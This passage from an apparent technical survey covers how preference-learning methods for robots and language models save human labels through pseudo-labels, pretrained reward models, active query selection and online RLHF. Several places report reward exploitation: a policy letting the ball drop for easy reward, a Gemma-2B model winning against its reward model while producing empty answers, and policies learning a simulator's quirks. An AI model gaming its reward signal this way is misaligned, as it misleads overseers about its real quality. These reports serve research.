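In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 labels to match reinforcement learning with the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On a walking task, Park and colleagues found that SURF's advantage was greatest with 50 or 100 labels.

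A pseudo-label extends what the reward model has already learned to more behaviour, but adds no new information about what the person wants. If the reward model is confidently wrong, its mistake can become training data. All the labels in these tests came from a simulated labeller that never errs, so the results don't show how often this would happen with real people. Learning from unlabelled data also doesn't always help. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier tried a different way of learning from unlabelled Atari images and found little benefit and less stable training.

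Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also help malicious users. Because it needs fewer labels, it makes desirable behaviour easier to teach, but also harmful behaviour if someone corrupts the preferences.

### Reward models pretrained on related tasks

Robot-arm tasks can require far more labels than walking. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) report in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that PEBBLE and similar methods had needed up to 50,000 simulated labels to solve some of these tasks. They also found that PEBBLE's exploration phase helped little with them, probably because the arm has to reach a particular object and then do something specific with it.

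Hejna and Sadigh addressed this by pretraining the reward model on ten other tasks with the same simulated arm. They used meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a few training steps on a new task give good predictions. For example, a reward model that has learned about opening windows and drawers has less to learn about opening doors. Each time new labels arrive, the system resets the reward model to this starting point and refits it to all the labels on the new task. Results were worse when they left out the reset.

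On six new tasks, Hejna and Sadigh used between 200 and 2,500 simulated labels, a twentieth as many as PEBBLE, and succeeded nearly every time on almost all of them. But the pretraining had used 25 variations of each of the ten earlier tasks, with 6,000 labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. These labels required no human work because the earlier tasks had known reward functions. Collecting them from people at 750 an hour would take 2,000 hours. The method therefore saves labels overall only if someone already has data on similar tasks or will reuse the reward model many times. Hejna and Sadigh also expect that training a reward model from scratch would be better for a very different task.

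They then tried the method on a real robot arm, a Franka Panda. They again simulated the labels, using 200 for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block, and trained the policies in a simulator before running them on the real arm. In the two reaching tests, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres for PEBBLE. In the two pushing tests, the average distances were 19 and 6 centimetres, compared with 28 and 17 for PEBBLE. All four of the method's averages were still outside the limits Hejna and Sadigh had set for success, which were 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 centimetres for pushing.

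### Labels from real people

Fewer experiments used labels from real people, and the people were often the researchers themselves or others who knew the field.

| Source | Behaviour | Who gave the labels | Labels | Help besides labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robot tasks | Contractors, and a researcher for two tasks | 700 per task | None |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game | None |
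| Christiano and colleagues | Hopper backflip | The researchers | 900 | None |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | Contractors | 3,400 or 6,800 per game | Expert demonstrations |
| Lee and colleagues | Hopper backflip | The researchers | 50 | Exploration |
| Lee and colleagues | Four-legged robot waving a leg | The researchers | 200 | Exploration |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Simulated arm closing a window | One expert user | 64 | 1.5 million simulated labels on other tasks |
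| Hejna and Sadigh | Simulated arm closing a door | One expert user | 100 | 1.5 million simulated labels on other tasks |

The number of labels used to teach a backflip fell from 900 to 50 in four years, but this isn't a controlled comparison. The two groups used different learning algorithms, neither measured the quality of the backflip numerically, and the labellers in both knew exactly how the system worked.

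Ibarz and colleagues found that labels from human contractors did about as well as simulated ones in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Part of the reason was that contractors chose the wrong clip in 5% to 10% of cases. These mistakes hardly mattered in most games, but they seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors also tried to help in ways that backfired. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring. The reward model learned this preference so well that letting the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart sometimes earned more reward.

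Human labels can also correct a badly designed reward. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged robot called Walker could get the maximum score on its standard task while walking on only one leg. With 200 human labels, they trained it to walk on both, an improvement the standard score alone would not have measured.

Hejna and Sadigh found that people often see no difference between the two behaviours in the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most, for example when an arm's joints are in slightly different positions. Experiments with simulated labellers had not revealed this problem. They let users skip such queries and chose more queries at random. On the window task, their method learned from 64 labels, while PEBBLE failed completely. On the door task, PEBBLE made some progress, probably because the arm could simply slam into the door. The pretrained reward model instead favoured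 grasping the handle first, and the researchers suspect that pretraining held their method back on this task.

In another test, four people who knew the field each gave 48 labels per policy to teach a simulated arm to reach a target. The pretrained method beat PEBBLE for all four. It tolerated some wrong labels, but its performance began to decline when fewer than about 75% of a person's labels agreed with the true reward.

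### Robot learning in 2026

Most robot research still uses simulated labellers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) attributes this to cost and notes that human labellers mostly appear in demonstrations of particular behaviours, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real robot arm that learned to lift a banana from five human labels and to open a drawer from ten. For each task, the researchers also recorded 50 attempts by a person controlling the arm from a keyboard, half of them successful, and created pseudo-labels for another 2,000 or 3,000 pairs of clips. The resulting policies did better than policies trained by imitation or on the human labels alone, but the researchers tested each policy only ten times.

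Five labels can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, which is too few to specify how to lift a banana. The recorded attempts supplied the movements, and the labels mainly had to help tell good attempts from bad ones. That takes much less information than teaching Hopper a backflip that nobody had demonstrated.

Other researchers are replacing comparisons with feedback that people already give. When a robot starts to make a mistake, a supervisor often takes over and corrects it. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats these interventions as evidence of what the supervisor prefers and uses them to guide learning on three manipulation tasks with a real Franka arm. A correction takes more effort than choosing between two clips, but it also shows the robot what to do instead.

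A robot can even learn to follow preferences on a new task without any preference labels for that task. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a model on labelled earlier tasks to recognise which preference a movement satisfies, then uses it to label demonstrations of a new task. In simulation, the model labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly, and the robot followed the requested preference 24.4 percentage points more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The preferences were mostly choices between two predefined options, and the new demonstrations had to contain examples of the relevant behaviour. The method also depended on the accuracy of the transferred labels, so mistakes on the earlier tasks could affect behaviour on the unlabelled new task.

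## Choosing which pair to ask about

A random query can waste a person's time, because the reward model may already predict the answer or the two samples may be equally good. Active selection is meant to send people only the most informative pairs, but it can do worse than random selection, as Christiano and colleagues found on some tasks. It is difficult because the system has to estimate how informative a label will be before anyone gives it.

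### The query loop

Most methods generate many candidate pairs, for example by running the policy or writing several answers to each prompt. They score each pair by how useful its label is likely to be, ask a person about the highest-scoring pair, refit the reward model, and repeat. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 candidate pairs of robot movements from random actions and searched them to choose each new query.

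A single reward model gives one prediction for each pair, with no sign of how far to trust it. Many methods therefore keep a range of reward functions that could be right, either as an ensemble or as a probability distribution. Each answer changes the probability of a reward function w by Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

If the developers also have demonstrations, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* recommends using them to update the distribution before the system starts choosing queries. Otherwise, people may spend time answering questions that the demonstrations would have settled.

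Choosing the best query at each step doesn't necessarily give the best sequence of queries, but finding the best sequence is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when queries are judged by how much information they provide, choosing step by step with about three times as many queries gets at least 95% of the information that the best sequence would.

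### Doubt that a label can remove

Suppose there are three reward models, all equally likely to be right, and two candidate pairs. For the first pair, the models put the chance that a person prefers option A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. For the second pair, all three put it at 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but only the answer on the first pair is evidence about which model is right, because the models' predictions differ there. On the second pair, all three models predict that the person is indifferent, so both answers are equally likely whichever model is right.

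Expected information gain captures this difference. It takes the total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew which model was right:

gain = H(average of pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the prediction of model i and H is the entropy. The first term is 1 bit for both pairs. For the first pair, the second term is the average of 0.47, 1 and 0.47, or 0.65 bits, so the expected gain is 0.35 bits. For the second pair, the second term is also 1 bit, so the expected gain is zero.

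If the person picks A in the first pair, the probability of the first model rises from 33% to 60% and that of the third drops to 7%. Either answer to the second pair leaves all three models at 33%.

This is consistent with the earlier result that near-ties have the most Fisher information. That result concerned a gap whose size was still unknown, whereas here all three models already predict a gap of zero.

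### Rules for scoring a pair

| Rule | Score | Pair with 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | Pair with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Closeness of the average p̄ to 0.5 | Highest possible | Highest possible |
| Volume removal | 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble variance | Average of (pᵢ − p̄)² | 0.107 | 0 |
| Expected information gain | H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ) | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |

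Uncertainty sampling is the simplest rule and can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. Ensemble variance can, and it is easy to compute.

Some of the methods that Liu and colleagues describe use the variance of the score gap instead of the variance of the predicted probability. The two can differ greatly. If three models predict gaps of 4, 7 and 10, the variance of the gap is 6, nearly twice the figure for the first pair in the table. But all three give the same winner a probability of at least 98%, so the expected information from a label is less than 0.01 bits.

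In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used volume removal to learn how people want a car to drive. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each possible reward function is a point in a space of weights. If people never erred, each answer would rule out every point on one side of a plane, and the best query would cut the remaining space in half. To allow for errors, the method multiplies each point's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would give the observed answer. The volume removed is the total probability lost. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that volume removal learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose queries actively.

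The volume-removal score depends only on the average prediction, so both pairs in the table get the same score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that even a query with two identical options gets the highest possible score. Either answer to such a query halves the probability of every reward function, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one restores their original values. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the highest-scoring query usually stopped at a different, more informative one.

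Experimental design, an older branch of statistics, starts from a single fitted model and asks how precisely a set of labels would determine its weights. If Δφ is the list of differences between the two samples' features, a query q contributes the matrix

I(q) = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

to the total Fisher information, M. This extends the earlier calculation for one gap to all the features together. A D-optimal design chooses queries to maximize the determinant of M, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest value of Δφᵀ M⁻¹ Δφ, so that no pair's gap remains much more uncertain than the others.

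Suppose that answers differ only in accuracy and length, and that each of 100 queries is a near-tie in which only one of these features differs, by one unit. With 90 queries about accuracy and 10 about length, the determinant of the information matrix is 22.5 × 2.5 = 56. With 50 of each, it reaches its maximum of 12.5 × 12.5 = 156, so the D-optimal design splits the queries evenly. Compared with the 90/10 split, the even split reduces the typical error in the weight on length from 0.63 to 0.28 but increases the error in the weight on accuracy from 0.21 to 0.28.

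All these rules try to learn the reward, but someone who only wants good answers doesn't need to know exactly how bad the worst ones are. Double Thompson sampling has this narrower goal. For a prompt x, it draws two reward functions from the current distribution and pairs the answer that each scores highest:

r₁, r₂ drawn from P(r | labels)

query = (the y with the highest r₁(x, y), the y with the highest r₂(x, y))

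If both draws lead to the same answer, the method draws again. It never shows people an answer that no plausible reward function ranks first. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) got their best results by combining this rule with an epistemic neural network, which is designed to represent uncertainty about its own predictions.

DPO has no separate reward model, so selection has to use the policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated by averaging −log π(y|x) over several answers. Among the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit score. This second step is nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling. A label that contradicts a large gap causes a large correction, but if the policy's implicit scores are reasonably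 accurate, most labels will agree with them. The rule gave no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle of querying and training took about 20 times as long.

Developers can also choose whom to ask. In some of the methods that Liu and colleagues describe, each person has a reliability β that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model. On a near-tie, the Fisher information is roughly proportional to β², so one label from a person with a β of 2 gives about as much information as four from a person with a β of 1. But developers have to estimate β, and a person may be reliable on some topics and unreliable on others.

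### Questions people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the preferred one. Using volume removal, the robot might offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but the person can't see the difference. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 also divides the range at 5 and is much easier to answer.

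Expected information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer, so it favours the easier question without a separate penalty for difficulty. In simulations of four robot and driving tasks, it led to faster learning than volume removal on every task. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, and slightly fewer than random queries.

Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour on the two simulated tasks. But they had first ranked the relevant features in words to make their answers more consistent, which ordinary users may not do. The study with people also didn't include random queries,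 so it provides evidence for information gain over volume removal but doesn't show how many human labels active selection saves.

Letting people answer "about equal" can help when the difference between two options is too small to see. In the simulations, a person shown two identical options would give this answer 46% of the time. Allowing it improved volume removal, because pairs of identical options no longer got the highest score, but information gain still led to faster learning.

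The system can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected information, and prove that the system should stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. If the penalty were 0.1 bits per question, the first pair in the three-model example would be worth asking about, but not the second.

### What optimal selection guarantees

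The winner can be clear even when the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap between A and B is somewhere from 2 to 6, A is better whatever the exact value. If it is somewhere from −0.2 to 0.3, the range is narrower, but either option could be better. D-optimal and G-optimal designs depend only on the widths of such ranges, while Zhao and Jun also consider where the ranges lie.

Their main algorithm divides the labels among the pairs to make the following as small as possible:

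the largest value, over all pairs, of (uncertainty about the gap) / (size of the gap)

Nobody knows the gaps in advance, so the algorithm works in rounds. It estimates the gaps, drops pairs whose winner is already clear, and chooses the next queries to settle the rest. Zhao and Jun prove that the final reward model picks the right winner in every pair in the pool, with any chosen probability below 1. The number of labels required depends on the actual gaps in that pool, whereas earlier guarantees assumed the worst case.

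They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any method that is equally reliable on all such problems. Ignoring logarithmic factors and fixed constants, the main term in their label count is at most 1/(8p(1 − p)) times this bound, where p is the probability of choosing the better option when the gap is largest. This factor is 2.8 if the largest gap is 3, but about 2,750 if it is 10. The algorithm is therefore close to optimal for moderate gaps, but the proof does not show this when the pool includes pairs for which the choice is nearly certain.

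Like the √(d/n) rule, the guarantee assumes fixed features, an exact model of people's choices and independent answers. It also requires that no pair is an exact tie. Developers need to know the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the pool, or a lower limit on it, to plan the first round. After the last round, people must repeat much of the labelling by answering the main list of queries again, because the proof doesn't allow the final model to use answers that influenced which queries came next.

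Picking the wrong winner counts as a failure whether the gap between the two options is 0.01 or 3, so the algorithm can use most of its labels on near-ties. Training a policy rarely requires a perfect ranking, though Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine distinctions.

Their second algorithm is simpler. At each step, it picks the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the plausible range for the gap) − |estimated gap|

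A range from 2 to 6 gives 2 − 4 = −2, while a range from −0.2 to 0.3 gives 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, so the second pair has priority. This rule produces the saving in the earlier example, where only one pair was close, but Zhao and Jun don't prove a general guarantee for it.

This simpler rule is the one they tested on real preferences, using existing labels from Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. They took the features from Gemma 2, a small language model they left unchanged. Over 50 runs, their rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other active methods. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

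Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher average scores to the answers chosen with Zhao and Jun's method than to those chosen with any alternative, though some differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy on the learned scores, and they leave open how much choosing better pairs improves a policy's behaviour.

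They tested the algorithm that has the general guarantee only on artificial data, using a modified version that reuses its labels. With budgets of 10,048 and 20,000 labels, it settled more pairs than the alternatives did. The pool had only 100 pairs, so these budgets allowed at least 100 labels per pair, far more than developers usually collect.

### How selection goes wrong

Every active rule depends on an estimate of uncertainty, which may be badly calibrated, meaning its confidence doesn't match how often the predictions are right. Suppose all three reward models give A a 99% chance of winning, but people prefer B. The expected information gain is zero, so the system won't choose the query that would reveal the mistake. Models can easily share a mistake like this if they started from the same network and learned from the same labels. Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the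 person's preferences, and the system then wastes queries on answers that a better model could have predicted.

Dwaracherla and colleagues found that both the estimate of uncertainty and the rule for using it were critical to their results. Experimental designs have a related weakness, because they approximate the reward model near its current weights. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks. The value of a pair also depends on assumptions about how people answer. If one answer in ten is random, the first pair in the three-model example is worth 0.28 bits instead of 0.35. Including some randomly chosen pairs gives the system a chance to find mistakes that all its models share.

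Sending queries in batches lets several people work at once and avoids a wait after every answer, but it creates another problem because the highest-scoring pairs are often nearly the same. Two copies of the first pair in the example appear to be worth 0.35 bits each. But once someone has answered the first copy, an independent answer to the second adds only 0.22 bits, and repeating the first answer adds nothing.

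Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, choose queries that are both informative and different from one another. They use a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that makes varied sets more likely. In its basic form, the chance of selecting two equally informative queries together is proportional to 1 − s², where s is their similarity. Two such queries with a similarity of 0.95 are about a tenth as likely to be selected together as two unrelated ones. The method performed best of the batch methods they compared.

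Similar queries can also accumulate over many rounds. In Zhao and Jun's artificial data, 40 of the 100 pairs were close and involved similar combinations of features. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting these pairs and neglected the other features, so it settled far fewer pairs than random selection did.

Outliers are a particular risk for experimental designs. A garbled answer may have features unlike those of any normal answer, and a query's contribution to the Fisher information grows with the square of the feature difference. If p stays the same, a difference five times as large contributes 25 times as much. The label may still be of little use for predicting preferences between normal answers, and people may judge nonsense inconsistently. A mistaken or dishonest label also does more damage when the query has this much influence. Limiting the size of the feature differences, or removing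 garbled samples before selection, reduces the problem.

Even a good rule for choosing pairs can select ones that are too close for people to judge, as Hejna and Sadigh found with a robot arm. Expected information gain can't prevent this if its model of the person wrongly predicts that they can see the difference. If people can't skip the query and have to guess, the guess is recorded as a label with the same weight in the loss as a considered judgement.

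Finally, labels chosen for one reward model may not suit a later one. Suppose the first model represents only accuracy and length, and the system chooses pairs that differ in those two features. A later model may also represent tone, but few of the labeled pairs may differ in tone. Random queries would have included some. The selected pairs are also a poor test set, because they overrepresent cases that were hard for the first model. Developers who plan to reuse their labels can choose some queries at random and keep a separate random set for testing, though the current model will then learn more slowly.

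## Saving labels when training language models

A language model can write many answers to the same prompt, and people have to compare only two of them, so developers have many pairs to choose from. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind combined online collection with active selection. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched what a standard version of RLHF achieved with 200,000. A month later, Oh and colleagues reported that active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the DeepMind team compared its method with labels collected before training, while Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random pairs collected during training.

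### Four ways to collect the labels

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms. All four start from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had been trained to imitate good answers but had no RLHF. They use the same 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64, on writing, coding, mathematics, science and other topics. Each prompt gives one query and one label.

| Algorithm | Source of the answers | Timing of updates | Choice of pair |
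|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | After all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Retraining from scratch every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 answers |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 answers on which an ensemble disagrees most |

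Periodic training works better with shorter periods, but each period requires training a new reward model and a new policy. The online algorithm instead adjusts the existing reward model and policy slightly after each batch.

### A small constant that prevents collapse

To train the policy, the algorithm takes two answers, A and B, and changes the probability of A in proportion to

P(A preferred to B) − ½ + ε

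It then does the same for B. The reward model supplies the preference probability, so this step needs no further labels. If A has a 60% chance of beating B, the update without ε pushes A up and B down, each with a strength of 0.10. With an ε of 0.02, the strength is 0.12 for A and 0.08 for B.

Asghari and colleagues call ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, online training improved the policy for a while, and then the win rate collapsed. Going back to a policy from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse results than adding ε.

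The paper doesn't explain why such a small constant is enough. In theory, a constant added to every signal averages out to zero if the answers come from exactly the policy being updated. But when the algorithm writes answers for queries, it chooses from only the five most likely tokens at each step, so the constant steadily moves probability towards tokens that are already likely and away from other tokens. Lowering the probability of a losing answer makes other text more likely, and some of that may be text that nobody wants. The constant may keep the policy coherent by countering this, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

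Another unusual feature of the algorithm is that it penalizes distance from a running average of recent policies, rather than from the starting policy. The policy can therefore end up far from where it started if it moves gradually. Early labels are then a poor guide to its current answers, so fresh labels matter more.

The team also tried training the policy directly on each batch of labels, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online algorithm.

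### Choosing two answers out of sixteen

For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The information-directed algorithm needs an estimate of its own uncertainty to choose among these pairs, so Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. Each small network uses the large network's internal representation of an answer to produce its own version of the score. The ensemble makes the reward model less than 5% larger.

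Each member of the ensemble has one part with fixed random weights and another that learns from the labels. Where there are enough labels, the trained part learns to compensate for the random part, so the members come to agree, but elsewhere their random differences remain. The algorithm calculates each member's preference probability for all 120 pairs and sends people the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance across members.

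In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and labeling that pair shows which reading is right.

### Separating the two gains

Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains, but they report the saving in labels only for the two combined. Their test isolates the effect of selection fairly well. The online and information-directed algorithms differ in which two answers they put in a query and in the design of the reward model's final layers, and the new design of the main scoring layers didn't help the other algorithms.

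Their test of online collection is harder to interpret because the online algorithm differs from the offline one in other ways too. It includes the constant ε. It trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, while the offline algorithm uses two random answers. After each batch of labels, it also trains on another 64 prompts that nobody labels. Some of the apparent gain from online collection may therefore come from making better use of the reward model. Periodic training is closer to the offline algorithm, but its policy first changes after 25,600 labels. The main comparison is at 20,000 labels, when periodic training has not yet collected any labels on answers from an improved policy.

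Some researchers use "online" for training on new answers without collecting new labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared training on a fixed set of labelled pairs with training on fresh answers from the current policy. A preference model fitted to the original labels judged the fresh answers, so neither approach used more human labels than the other. Training on fresh answers generally gave better results on four public datasets when both policies had moved equally far from the starting policy. Better coverage or higher-quality answers in the data did not convincingly explain the difference, and it persisted with larger policies.

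The offline baseline in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* already has this advantage. It keeps generating new answers for a fixed reward model to score, and only the labels are old. Any further gain must come from new labels on the improving policy's answers and from the other changes.

Dwaracherla and colleagues, several of them from the same team, had earlier tested selection with a fixed policy. They trained only the reward model and used it to pick the best of 100 answers from Gemini Nano, a small language model. A larger reward model simulated the labels. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 random queries with about a tenth as many labels.

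Even here, measuring uncertainty produced only part of the saving. Another part came from asking about the kind of answer the system would eventually give, which online collection also does. The random queries compared two ordinary answers from Gemini Nano, but the finished system gives only the best of 100. A simpler rule, which favoured answers that already had high scores and ignored uncertainty, also beat random queries, though by much less than double Thompson sampling did.

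Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the highest-variance rule that the 2026 algorithm uses. It worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, possibly because it kept selecting answers that had uncertain scores but were unlikely to be the best. This problem may matter less when the policy is improving and most of its 16 answers are reasonable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* doesn't compare the two rules.

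### Tenfold and thousandfold

The tenfold saving was measured at one model size, with simulated labels. The labels came from a reward model trained on real human choices and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the model being trained. The reward model's choices are drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, so its errors, unlike those of real people, follow exactly the pattern that the learning algorithm assumes.

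The same simulator also judged the results. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that it prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. A policy can raise this number by learning quirks of the simulator that people don't share, and a more label-efficient algorithm may learn those quirks faster too. The label counts also leave out the simulated judgements that the team used to tune the algorithms, which a team working with people would have to pay for. Asghari and colleagues say they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

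The paper's largest figure, a thousandfold saving, is a projection. It uses the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. The larger b is, the faster the policy's losing rate falls as labels accumulate. The curves predict that the information-directed algorithm with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. But the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the prediction extends the first curve at least fivefold and the second 5,000-fold.

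Such a projection is sensitive to small errors in b. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

Savings in labels can also look large when extra labels barely help the baseline. If b were 0.1 for the baseline, ten times as many labels would reduce its losing rate only from 30% to 24%. A method that achieved the same reduction without extra labels would be credited with a tenfold saving, even though it improved behaviour only modestly.

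### Random pairs collected online

Oh and colleagues collected data online even when they selected pairs at random. In both versions of their experiment, the current policy wrote the answers, a model labeled some of the pairs, and DPO trained the policy on the labeled pairs. They used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The labels came from three reward models or from members of the GPT-5 family, not from people.

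Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, labeller and model, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5 supplying labels for instruction following, the model trained on random pairs beat the starting model 54.7% of the time. The model trained on selected pairs won 49.0% of the time, so by this measure training had not improved it. A cycle of querying and training took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without. The extra computing time could be worthwhile if the labels came from doctors or lawyers, but only if selection reduced the number of labels needed.

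The experiment also shows that win rates can be misleading when the same model supplies the labels and judges the result. With Gemma-2B, answers got shorter during training until all 16 answers the researchers sampled were empty, yet the win rate according to the reward model was above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, where this kind of overoptimization shows up as a loss of ability.

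Active selection did better on this measure in one fragile setting. Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness on random pairs, lost an average of 9.6 percentage points of accuracy over three runs with one reward model and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, its accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting level. The results for random pairs varied widely between runs because only some runs collapsed.

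This protection did not hold on every task. On instruction following, with labels from a stronger reward model, two of the models lost more than 9 points on average with either method. With a weaker reward model, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 points with random ones.

### Good pairs for DPO

The best pairs for fitting a reward model may not be the best for training a policy directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of choosing pairs, using the resulting data both to fit a reward model and to train a policy with DPO. 30 open models each answered every prompt. A language model scored answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the answer in each pair with the higher average was labelled as preferred.

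The two new rules select pairs in which one answer is likely to be much better than the other, while allowing for uncertainty about the scores. DRTS works like double Thompson sampling, except that it pairs the best answer under one draw with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible score gap.

| Choice of pair | Average gain after DPO, four benchmarks | Reward model's gain, RewardBench 2 |
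|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Highest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large gap, DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large gap, DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as noise. With the large-gap rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. They base their claim to match other methods with as little as one-sixth of the data on this result. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to do as well as they did with the full dataset.

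Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection here, although it had worked best for Dwaracherla and colleagues. It tends to pair two strong answers, which helps to find the best of 100 answers but gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

The last row suggests that DPO can improve a policy a great deal without learning anything new about what people want. The method in that row always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It uses no labels, yet it gave the highest average after DPO. Much of the gain from DPO on these data may therefore come from general differences in quality that anyone could have predicted.

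The ranking of the methods also depends on how the policy is trained. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, the large-gap rules still did well, but the method without labels did much worse. Random pairs did remarkably well with both alternatives when there were enough pairs. After DPO, more than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which compares chatbot answers automatically.

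### Choosing prompts before pairs

Some prompts may not be worth labeling, whichever answers the labeler compares. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) look for these prompts before anyone labels them. A model writes five answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model estimates, for every pair, the probability p that one answer is preferred to the other. The prompt's preference variance is the average of (p − ½)² over the pairs. "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because most of the answers are alike. "How to hack a computer?" has a high variance because the model refuses in some answers and helps in others.

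Preference variance, unlike ensemble variance, uses a single reward model. It measures how much that model's scores differ between answers to the same prompt, so it favours prompts with large score gaps even if the model's predictions are already certain.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Prompts with almost no variance therefore change the policy very little. The bound doesn't imply that prompts with high variance produce useful updates, and it is fairly loose, since the variance has to fall eightfold to halve the bound.

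They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the tenth of the UltraFeedback collection with the highest variance. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.8% to 34.3%, compared with 32.5% after training on the whole collection. This doesn't show how well a random tenth would have done. In a separate test with two models and two collections of prompts, training on the half with the highest variance beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The reward model that measured the variance also supplied the labels in this test.

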